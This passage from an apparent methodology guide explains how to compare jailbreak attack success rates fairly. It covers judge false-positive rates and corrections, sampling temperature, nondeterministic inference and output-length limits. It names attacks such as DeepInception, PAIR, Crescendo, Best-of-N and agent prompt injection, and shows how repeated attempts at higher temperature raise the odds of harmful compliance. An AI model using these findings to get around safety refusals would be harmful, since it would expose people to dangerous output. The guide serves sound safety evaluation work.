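| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource language attack, which puts requests into languages such as Zulu, ranked first under phrase matching and last under the rubric judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were only translations.

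No judge was always the strictest. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, which wraps requests in fiction, while the rubric judge counted 56 out of 150. On Vicuna, the rubric judge counted persuasive prompts as successful for all 50 requests, while phrase matching counted 46. So for at least four requests, the rubric judge counted an answer that contained a refusal phrase as a success.

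These figures don't show which judge was right. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their rubric judge against human labels, and they ran the rubric on a different model than Souly and colleagues did, so the accuracy that Souly and colleagues measured doesn't carry over. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts and then, as a judge, ranked that attack first. The judging procedures also handled several responses to one request differently. Phrase matching accepted any response without a refusal phrase, while the classifier saw only the response that a separate scoring model chose. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, but the 93-point gap and the translated requests together are strong evidence that phrase matching overstated that attack's success.

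### Why many responses magnify false alarms

When Nguyen and colleagues repeated each unmodified request 100 times, the attack success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the rubric judge. The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

False alarms add up over repeated attempts in the same way as real successes, because one mistaken verdict is enough for a goal to count as met. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it would wrongly count 63.4% of goals as met after 100 failed responses per goal. Picking the highest-scoring response has the same effect, because a response that the judge overrates is more likely to be picked. If the mistakes are correlated, for example because one request keeps producing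 the same misleading answer, the false alarms add up more slowly.

False alarms alone probably don't explain the rubric judge's 50% success rate, since the researcher who informally read the answers mostly agreed with the judge. But a judge that wrongly marked just 0.7% of responses as successful attacks would give the same figure for a model that never complied.

In the invented comparison, this problem affects the baseline more than the defended system. If the benchmark's judge wrongly marked 2% of failed attempts as successes, a system that resisted every attack would still show an attack success rate of 18.3% within ten attempts, which is most of the published 22.0%.

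### How judge errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of responses are real successes, with one response per goal. The judge correctly counts $\mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha$ of all responses and wrongly counts $\mathrm{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$, so the expected measured rate is

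$$E[\hat{A}] = \mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, human readers found 73 successes among 330 responses, or 22.1%. The accuracy and precision reported for JailbreakBench's judge instructions imply that the judge correctly flagged 55 of those 73 (a TPR of 75%) and wrongly flagged 30 of the other 257 (an FPR of 12%), for a total of 85, or 25.8%. This is close to the human rate because the 18 successes the judge missed partly offset its 30 false alarms.

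The same judge would do much worse on a safer system. If the true rate were 2%, the measured rate would be about 13%, nearly all of it false alarms. A judge overstates the attack success rate whenever the true rate is below $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{TPR})$. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4% would overstate any true rate below 28.6%, which includes the rates of most systems considered well defended.

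The developer's 4.0% could hide very different true rates. If the defended system never failed and the judge had an FPR of 4%, it would flag 12 of the 300 responses on average and report 4.0%. If the judge made no false alarms but caught only one success in five, 4.0% would mean a true rate of 20%. An FPR of 4% is not unusually high. The most accurate of the six judges in the same study, JADES, had FPRs of 3.9% and 5.8% on two sets of human-labelled responses. (The set with 3.9% leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the figure for a system that mostly refuses could be lower.)

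A single judge can also treat two systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those numbers fix the judge's error rates, which look like this for 100 responses from each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
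| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Real failures that the judge counts | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System A looks 14 points safer only because the judge is less likely to count its responses as successful attacks. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem, because that accuracy is 80% for both.

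The choice of judge can also reverse real comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored two Anthropic models with two judges. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge based on ChatGPT.

If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both systems, however, the order is safe. Subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

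$$E[\hat{A}_1]-E[\hat{A}_2] = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$$

A judge has a positive $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ if it labels real successes as successes at a higher rate than it labels failures as successes. Its errors then shrink the gap but don't reverse it, although sampling error still can.

### Correcting a rate for judge errors

Someone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

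$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\hat{A}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges, along with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about both the error rates and the test results. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for System B, both of which equal the true rate of 0.5.

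The correction is unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected rate when the difference is 0.6, and ten points when it is 0.1. If TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about real success, and no correction is possible.

Correcting for error rates can also make a comparison less accurate if a developer measures the rates on one system and applies them to another. For example, using System A's error rates to correct System B's raw figure of 0.60 gives 0.73. This widens the gap between the systems from 14 points to 23, although the true gap is zero.

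Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real data, though from exam questions rather than attacks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave almost no difference, but with an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The formula could not give a useful answer because the judge's TPR and FPR for Gemma differed by only about 0.09.

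Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates measured on one set of responses remain valid for another if its mistakes depend only on whether a response is really a success. Fiedler accepts this but shows how badly a correction based on those rates can fail when the condition doesn't hold. Assuming that it holds is risky when comparing a defended system with an undefended one, since a defence often changes how the system words its answers.

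Very low attack success rates are also hard to verify because checking the judge takes many human labels. Suppose readers label 100 responses from failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly flagged four. The 95% Wilson interval for its false positive rate (FPR) is 1.6% to 9.8%, which is too wide to show whether a measured attack success rate of 4.0% includes any real successes. Narrowing the interval to about one point either way would take roughly 1,500 labelled failures. With only 300 responses in the test, having people read them all would be less work.

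### Rescoring saved responses

The best remedy is to obtain both systems' saved responses and rescore them with one judge, using the same model version, instructions and threshold. Both rates then use the same definition of success. People should also label some of each system's responses so that the developer can calculate the judge's true and false positive rates for each system separately.

Each of the two systems needs its own set of labels for checking the judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as compliance, a mistake that was rare with other models. A defence can also introduce a new style, for example by answering a safe part of the request or adding a standard warning. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs became less reliable on other models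 and defences, and that many performed close to random guessing.

The readers shouldn't know which system produced a response. To save effort, they can read every response that the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. In the invented comparison, reading the defended system's 12 flagged responses would show how many were false alarms. If the readers then sampled a third of the other 288, each success they found would stand for about three that the judge had missed, enough to add a percentage point to the rate.

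Rescoring saved responses can't always show what a different judge would have found in the original run. If the baseline's harness stopped attempting a goal after its judge marked a response as a success, and the new judge rejects that response, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have worked. The rescored rate is then a lower bound on the success rate for the full attempt budget. An adaptive attack may also have used the original judge to choose its next step, so the saved responses would come from an attack tuned to that judge. A response cut off at the output-length limit may lack the part that would have settled the verdict.

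The new judge may also fail to give a verdict. Some language models refuse to process harmful text, which is why the comparison of six judges used a model without the usual refusals for the five judges that needed one. If the harness records a missing verdict as a failed attack, the most harmful responses could lower the attack success rate. The developer should count missing verdicts separately and have a person read those responses. Scoring the same responses twice would show whether the judge's verdicts vary from run to run.

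Many teams publish an attack success rate without the responses behind it. The developer can still run the benchmark's judge on the defended system's responses and report that figure beside the one from their own judge. The figure from the benchmark's judge then uses the same definition of success as the published baseline, but the judge's error rates on the baseline system remain unknown.

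## Checking sampling temperature and repeatability

In the invented comparison, the developer tested the defended system at temperature 0, while the other team tested the published system at 1.0. A model nearly always gives its highest-ranked answer at temperature 0 but sometimes gives a less likely one at 1.0. An attacker with ten attempts at 1.0 therefore has ten chances to get a less likely answer.

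### How temperature changes the odds

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible next token $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the top token gets nearly all of the probability, and a high temperature narrows them. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

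Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request in only two ways, with a refusal or with a compliant opening such as "Sure", and that the opening settles the rest of the answer. If the refusal's score is higher by $d$, the chance of the compliant opening is $1/(1+e^{d/T})$. These are the results for one request where the refusal leads by 4 and another where the compliant opening leads by 4:

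| Temperature | Refusal leads: success per attempt | Refusal leads: success within 10 | Compliance leads: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 98.2% |
| 2.0 | 11.9% | 71.9% | 88.1% |

For the first request, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 makes the compliant opening about 54 times as likely, and raising it further to 2.0 multiplies that likelihood by nearly seven. For the second request, a higher temperature helps the defender because the model sometimes refuses when it would otherwise have complied.

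A real model samples from thousands of possible tokens at every step, and an answer that starts by complying can still turn into a refusal. Very high temperatures also produce incoherent text, which a strict judge won't count as a success. The effect of temperature on a whole benchmark therefore depends on the mix of goals and on the judge.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

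The same input often produces different outputs even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

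Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

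Greedy outputs can vary for reasons other than batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that they also varied with the type and number of GPUs, the chips that run the model, and that storing numbers at higher precision removed nearly all of the variation. Chouldechova and colleagues used a setting that should have been equivalent to greedy decoding, yet some requests succeeded in some of their 49 runs and failed in others.

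Commercial models vary too, some much more than others. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. They report exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Fixing it makes the random draws repeatable, but rounding can still vary between runs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports occasional differences in thousands of completions from OpenAI's API despite fixed seeds.

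Developers who run a model on their own servers can get repeatable output if they accept slower responses. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat a run above temperature 0.

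### How often the verdict changes at temperature 0

Most differences in wording don't turn a refusal into compliance. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes, using three small open-weight models. An automated scorer gave a different label in 0.51% of the safety comparisons. A reviewer read 63 of the changed answers and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which put the corrected rate at about 0.16%. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misread.

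Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect prompts on one server. The label changed for 22 of them with the standard software and for none with batch-invariant kernels, so batching caused those changes.

In a larger test of 15 models, the automated rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes in the other direction by 159 to 81, so batching didn't consistently make the models less safe. On a benchmark with 300 goals, 0.16% is less than one goal and 2.39% is about seven. Seven goals would matter in the invented comparison, where the attacker met only 12 against the defended system. Since the 2.39% comes from an automated scorer with no human check, the true figure for that model may be lower.

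### How often the verdict changes at higher temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, without adding any attack. Each model answered each request five times, with different seeds, at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. These are the averages for the four models:

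| Temperature | Requests with more than one label in five runs | Average share of runs with a request's most common label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.9% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 95.0% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 94.2% |

The first measure, which Larsen calls the flip rate, more than doubles between temperature 0 and 1.0, while the second falls by only 3.5 points. The changes differ so much because one differing answer out of five is enough to count as a flip. Among requests that flipped, an average of about 1.5 of the five answers differed from the most common label. The flip rate also depends on the number of runs, just as a within-K rate does, and it reached 24.9% over all 20 runs of each request.

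Larsen's 7.8% at temperature 0 is far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the two figures measure different things. Larsen used three labels, counted any change of label across five runs, and relied on a judge model without human review. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduces the 24.9% figure to 11.4%.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also caused some of the flips. It ran at temperature 1.0, its API's default. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 154 requests got five identical answers at temperature 0, yet the judge gave mixed labels to the answers for nine of those requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one of 643 requests.

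Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label differed from the majority label of the 20 answers about 7.5% of the time. That figure mixes four temperatures, but a benchmark normally uses one. A single answer's label differed from the majority label of the five answers at the same temperature 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% of the time at 1.0.

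Which answers count as "wrong" is also debatable. If a model refuses a request four times and complies once, using the majority label would count the result as a refusal and hide the attacker's success.

A single run can also estimate the average reasonably well even when many individual requests get an untypical label, because unusual refusals and unusual successes partly cancel out. If the attacker in the invented comparison had a 4% chance of meeting each of the 300 goals, the number met in one run would have a standard deviation of about 3.4, so a developer who counted 12 successes in one run might well count nine or 15 in the next. If instead 12 goals always succeeded and the rest never did, every run would give 12. Repeating the run a few times would help the developer tell these cases apart.

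Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 80% of its answers shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. HarmBench has 100 copyright goals, so its results may vary more from run to run than those of a benchmark without any.

Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to help anyone. But the models were also less consistent at 1.0, which can help an attacker who can repeat a request, so the lower average alone doesn't show that raising the temperature made the models safer.

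### A steady average with changing goals

Chouldechova and colleagues' replication of the Generation Exploitation experiment shows that an average can stay steady while the results for individual requests change. The original experiment used 49 settings, which vary the temperature (up to 1.0) and two limits on which tokens the model may draw from. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat 49 times under each setting, and later added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

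The within-49 rate rose with temperature, while the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. To see why, the researchers estimated a separate chance of success for each request. As the temperature rose, that chance fell for many requests but went from almost zero to small for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot rate. The within-49 rate still rose because requests that had often succeeded were usually still likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts, while the small chances added up over that many attempts.

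An invented set of 100 goals gives the same pattern:

| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt, 20 easier goals | 100% | 60% |
| Chance per attempt, 80 harder goals | 0% | 10% |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| Within-49 rate | 20% | 99.5% |

In this example, temperature would appear to have no effect in a test with one attempt per goal, but an enormous effect in a test with 49. The real results fit this pattern less closely. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the average doesn't always stay steady.

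Larsen's results are compatible with those of Chouldechova and colleagues. Larsen counted changes in individual requests and found more of them as the temperature rose. Chouldechova and colleagues' one-shot rate is an average over requests, so it can stay the same when changes in opposite directions offset each other.

### Does the target's temperature need to be reported?

Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. Changing the target model's temperature from 0 to 1.0 during the evaluation moved the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points. The rate rose for some attacks and fell for others, but the order of the results stayed the same.

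This supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They used the same temperature for every attack in each comparison, so the results suggest that someone ranking attacks can choose any temperature and use it throughout. The results don't show that a rate measured at temperature 0 is comparable with one measured at 1.0. In the invented comparison, 22.0% and 4.0% differ by 18 points, which is the largest shift they found, so a shift of that size could account for the whole difference.

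The size of the shift is also uncertain. Monteuuis and colleagues say in their discussion of the results that they used ten prompts, so one changed verdict in a run moves the rate by ten percentage points. But the confidence interval formula in an appendix uses 1,000 prompts. Ten is more plausible, because they took the prompts from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful goals. With ten prompts and five seeds, each condition would have 50 results, and results for the same prompt under different seeds are not independent. That sample is too small to establish that temperature has no systematic effect.

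### When the judge is random too

A language model used as a judge also has a temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues asked the judge for up to ten verdicts on the same answer and counted a success only if all of them were "harmful". With the judge at temperature 0, requiring ten verdicts instead of one made no difference. Under the ten-verdict rule, the success rate for Crescendo was 86% at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.0.

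The paper's introduction describes this 54-point difference as an increase, saying that a higher judge temperature "inflates" the success rate based on a single verdict. The results section instead reports a fall, from 86% to 32%, under a rule that required ten verdicts to agree. This is the only 54-point difference in the results, and the paper's tables don't settle the matter because they list only models, settings and prompts. The evidence therefore doesn't support the introduction's claim.

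The ten-verdict rule can turn a little randomness in the judge's verdicts into a large drop in the measured success rate. If the judge calls an answer harmful with probability $q$ each time, independently, the probability that all ten verdicts are "harmful" is $q^{10}$. For $q = 0.9$, that is only 35%. If the judge recognised each successful answer about 91% of the time, the rule would lower a success rate of 86% to 32%. With a single verdict, the rate would fall only to about 78%.

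At a judge temperature of 0.5, requiring the judge to flag an answer ten times instead of once lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues treat the single-verdict rate as inflated and the stricter one as a correction. But a judge whose verdicts vary randomly can miss real successes as well as raise false alarms, so the ten-verdict rule discards real successes along with the false alarms. The stricter rate measures how consistently the judge flags an answer, not how often the attack works. A majority vote would reduce the randomness with less bias toward either kind of error.

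An attack tool may also use repeated verdicts earlier, when it selects which attack prompts to keep. Monteuuis and colleagues found that keeping only prompts that passed ten checks in a row, rather than one, raised the later success rate by 12 to 30 points. Two teams' "Best-of-N" results could differ by that much because one team selected its prompts more strictly.

Changing the seed moved most results by 20 points or less. But for Best-of-N with the larger judge, results under the ten-verdict rule varied by 50 points between seeds, partly because there were few prompts. PAIR and TAP, which refine a prompt over several rounds, varied less. Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds when the size of the rate matters.

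Monteuuis and colleagues report that the attacks kept the same order despite this variation, with PAIR doing best, followed by TAP and then Best-of-N. That is useful to someone choosing an attack for a test, but it doesn't show how two defended systems would rank, which is what the developer in the invented comparison wants to know. All the models were open-weight, and the researchers leave open whether the findings apply to commercial systems with extra filters.

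### Temperature 0 against temperature 1.0

It would be convenient if the developer could multiply the 4.0% by some factor to convert it to temperature 1.0. The two-opening model from earlier shows why no such factor exists. Suppose that at temperature 0 the attack succeeds on 12 goals and fails on the other 288. Suppose also that compliance leads by 4 on each of the 12, and that refusal leads by the same amount on all of the others. That amount could be large or small without changing the result at temperature 0:

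| Refusal's lead on the other 288 goals | Rate at temperature 0 | One-shot rate at 1.0 | Within-10 rate at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 15.4% | 73.0% |

The published baseline is 22.0% within ten attempts at temperature 1.0. The defended system would do far better than this baseline in the first row, slightly better in the second and far worse in the third. A test at temperature 0 shows which opening scores higher for each goal but not by how much, and that margin determines the result at 1.0. Repeating the test at temperature 0 wouldn't help much because it would mostly produce the same answers, so the developer has to test the defended system at 1.0.

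The right temperature for a claim about a product is the one its users get. Anyone who used the API for Claude 3.5 Haiku without choosing a temperature got 1.0, as Larsen did with the judge. If the developer's product also runs at 1.0, the 4.0% measured at temperature 0 comes from a configuration no user has, and is little help in estimating how often attacks would succeed against the deployed system. If the product is fixed at temperature 0, the 4.0% comes from the right setting, but it still can't be compared with a baseline measured at 1.0.

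Some products let users set the temperature, so an attacker can set it too. Developers of these products should test several temperatures and report the highest rate with the setting that produced it. Kadadekar likewise recommends testing with the same batch size and serving software as the deployed system.

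## Checking output-length limits

In the hypothetical comparison, the developer's harness capped every answer at 512 tokens, while the other team's harness allowed 4,096. In English, those limits are very roughly 400 and 3,000 words. The judge scores only what the model wrote before the limit, so the same answer can get different verdicts under the two limits.

### What the missing text can change

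Here are four invented answers to harmful requests, scored by a judge that reads the content and doesn't just look for refusal phrases:

| What the model would write without a limit | Verdict at 512 tokens | Verdict at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A long introduction, then harmful code from token 600 | Failure | Success |
| Harmful content, then a refusal at token 550 | Success | Depends on the judge |
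| The start of a real attempt, then nonsense from token 520 | Success | Depends on the judge |
| 700 tokens of reasoning, then a harmful answer | No answer to judge | Success |

In the first case, the short limit lowers the attack success rate. HarmBench's rules make this likely for some goals. When a request asks for code, the response has to contain code, so a response doesn't count if its first 512 tokens only explain a plan. For copyrighted text, the judging program compares chunks of the response with chunks of the original, and a response that stops early may contain too little of the original to match.

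A model can also refuse first and comply later. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on such responses, which they produced by taking a model without the usual refusals and prompting it to start with one. Their own judge classified 95.7% of the responses correctly, while phrase matching classified 45.2% correctly. But even an accurate judge will count such a response as a refusal if the length limit cuts it off before the harmful part. Because the researchers produced these responses on purpose, the test doesn't show how often a defended system answers this way.

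In the second and third cases, the short limit can raise the rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes models that start to comply and then switch to a safe response. The StrongREJECT rubric gives such an answer zero if the judge decides that the model refused, while HarmBench's rules still count harmful content that comes with warnings. HarmBench's approach seems closer to what matters to an attacker, who still has the first 549 tokens if the model refuses at token 550.

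### The HarmBench experiment

Mazeika and colleagues included the output-length limit in their definition of the attack success rate. In their formula, the judge scores $f_T(x)$, the $T$ tokens that the model $f$ generates in response to a test input $x$. Changing $T$ changes what the rate measures, even if the model, attack and judge stay the same.

To see how much this mattered, they varied the number of output tokens and measured the success rates of several attacks by phrase matching. Changing the length shifted the rate by up to 30%, presumably percentage points. Earlier papers hadn't used a standard length, so the researchers called comparisons between them "effectively meaningless".

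With greedy decoding, a longer answer begins with the same words as a shorter one, apart from occasional rounding differences. When refusals are detected by phrase matching, the extra tokens can add a refusal phrase but can't remove one that is already there. The measured attack success rate therefore falls or stays level as the limit rises, so a team that generated only a few tokens would tend to report a higher rate.

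The measured attack success rate can fall as answers get longer even if the answers are no safer. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that the phrase lists used to detect refusals can include words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", which also appear in usable harmful instructions. A longer answer is more likely to contain one of these words, so a successful attack is more likely to be counted as a refusal.

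Mazeika and colleagues chose HarmBench's limit of 512 tokens because they considered it long enough for their new judge's results to stabilize. They also found this judge less sensitive to length than phrase matching. The 33 models they tested all date from early 2024 or before, so their choice is weak evidence that 512 tokens is enough for newer models that write longer answers or reason before they answer.

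More recent evidence suggests that length can matter much less. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested 15 models with limits of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens and found that the attack success rate "does not vary much". The rate was highest at 2,048, so either late refusals and nonsense offset some of the gain from the extra harmful content revealed at 4,096, or the difference was noise.

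Both limits in the invented comparison are in that range, which is some evidence that length alone wouldn't explain a gap of 18 percentage points. But the models in that study complied with an average of 44% of the benchmark's harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and a model that complies that often probably starts complying early in its answer. A defended system that rarely complies could behave differently. A small average effect across 15 models also doesn't rule out a large effect for a particular model.

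In the invented comparison, the developer's lower limit would tend to raise the 4.0% under phrase matching, so the defended system might look worse than it is. It is more likely to make the system look better than it is if the scoring uses a judge that checks for harmful content.

### Reasoning models that never reach an answer

A reasoning model writes out its working before the answer that the user sees. On many services, the working counts toward the output-length limit. If the limit is 512 tokens and the model uses all of them on its working, the judge receives an empty answer.

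Most judges would count an empty response as a failed attack. HarmBench's rules exclude very short responses, the StrongREJECT rubric gives zero to a response with no content, and an outcome check finds that nothing happened. Phrase matching would count it as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

Suppose an attack on a reasoning model would succeed on 30 of 300 goals if every answer could finish. At 512 tokens, the model runs out of room while reasoning on 24 of those 30 goals and on 100 of the other 270. The same run then gives three different rates, none of them close to the true one:

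| Treatment of the 124 empty answers | Goals counted as met | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 6 of 300 | 2.0% |
| Left out | 6 of 176 | 3.4% |
| Counted as successes | 130 of 300 | 43.3% |
| None empty, because every answer could finish | 30 of 300 | 10.0% |

Leaving out the empty answers doesn't solve the problem, because in this example the limit removed successes more often than failures. That may happen in practice too. *Safe2Harm* (2025) notes that harmful responses are associated with longer thinking, and it found that most attacks did better against Qwen3 models with thinking mode on. There is little direct evidence on how often a limit leaves reasoning models without an answer, so developers have to check their own logs.

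### Step and context limits in agent tests

Agent harnesses usually limit the number of steps in a run, where a step is one call to the model and any tool use that follows. An outcome check records a failed attack if the run ends before the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, and utility falls if the run ends before the agent finishes the user's task. Attack goals with two parts are especially sensitive to the step limit, because the agent may complete only one part before the run ends.

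A defence can lower the attack success rate just by using up steps. Suppose a harness allows 20 steps, the user's task takes 12, and the attacker's instruction takes another four. An undefended agent can do both in 16. If the defence adds a checking step before each step, the run needs 32 and the harness stops it at 20. The attack fails even if the checks never catch anything. The problem would show up in the utility score here, because the user's task alone now takes 24 steps, which is over the limit.

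If the agent follows the injected instruction before doing the user's task, the output-length limit may cut off only the user's task. The run then counts as both a successful attack and a failed user task.

The output-length limit on each step can also cut off a tool call partway through, so that it can't run. A harness would record this as resistance to the attack, even though the agent had started to carry it out.

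A context limit is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both input and output, so a longer input leaves less room for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues used a context limit of 2,048 tokens for two of their models, and one of their attacks placed 20 example exchanges before each request. If those exchanges averaged 90 tokens each, they would take up 1,800 tokens and leave only 248 for the request and the answer. Two attacks can therefore leave very different amounts of room for the answer under the same context limit.

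In a long agent run, the context fills up with documents and tool results. Some software then ends the run, while other software drops the oldest text. Dropping text could help the defender by removing the injection, or reduce utility by removing the user's original instruction.

### How far cut-off answers could move the rate

Suppose 60 of the developer's 300 answers hit the 512-token limit, including two of the 12 successes. The other ten successes were among the 240 answers that finished. If nobody knows how the 60 would have ended, the rate could be as low as 10 of 300 (3.3%) or as high as 70 of 300 (23.3%). The published 22.0% is within that range, so the cut-off answers alone make the ranking uncertain.

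In general, if $n$ is the number of answers, $c$ the number that hit the limit and $m$ the number of successes among those that finished, the rate for complete answers, $A$, satisfies

$$\frac{m}{n} \;\le\; A \;\le\; \frac{m+c}{n}$$

The width of this range is $c/n$, the share of answers that hit the limit. With ten successes among the finished answers, the upper end stays below 22.0% as long as no more than 55 answers were cut off.

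The lower end of the range depends on what the judge counts as a success. If harmful content counts even when a refusal follows it, the two cut-off successes would still be successes however the responses continued, and the range becomes 4.0% to 23.3%.

The upper end of 23.3% is a worst case, which assumes that all 60 cut-off answers were successes. Only ten of the 240 finished answers were (4.2%), but the developer can't assume that the cut-off answers had the same success rate. Refusals are often short, so an answer that runs to 512 tokens is more likely to be a success than one that stops after a sentence.

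The range gets much wider when each goal has several attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of hitting the limit, about 89% of goals ($1-0.8^{10}$) will have at least one cut-off attempt in ten. The upper end of the range would be at least that high, even if no finished attempt succeeded. For a within-10 rate, the limit has to be high enough that cut-off attempts are very rare.

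If an agent completes the action the attacker wanted before reaching a limit, the attack has succeeded. For example, a payment to the attacker counts as a success even if the harness then stops the run. The outcome is unknown only for runs that hit a limit before the attacker's goal was met. Utility has a similar range, which depends on how many stopped runs left the user's task unfinished.

### Finding out how the answers would have ended

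The developer should first log why each answer ended. Software that runs language models usually reports whether the model finished on its own or reached the length limit, and the harness can record time-outs, filters and step limits separately. The developer can then report the share of cut-off answers beside the attack success rate and treat their outcomes as unknown. Answers stopped by a filter in the defended system belong in a separate category, because the defence caused them to end.

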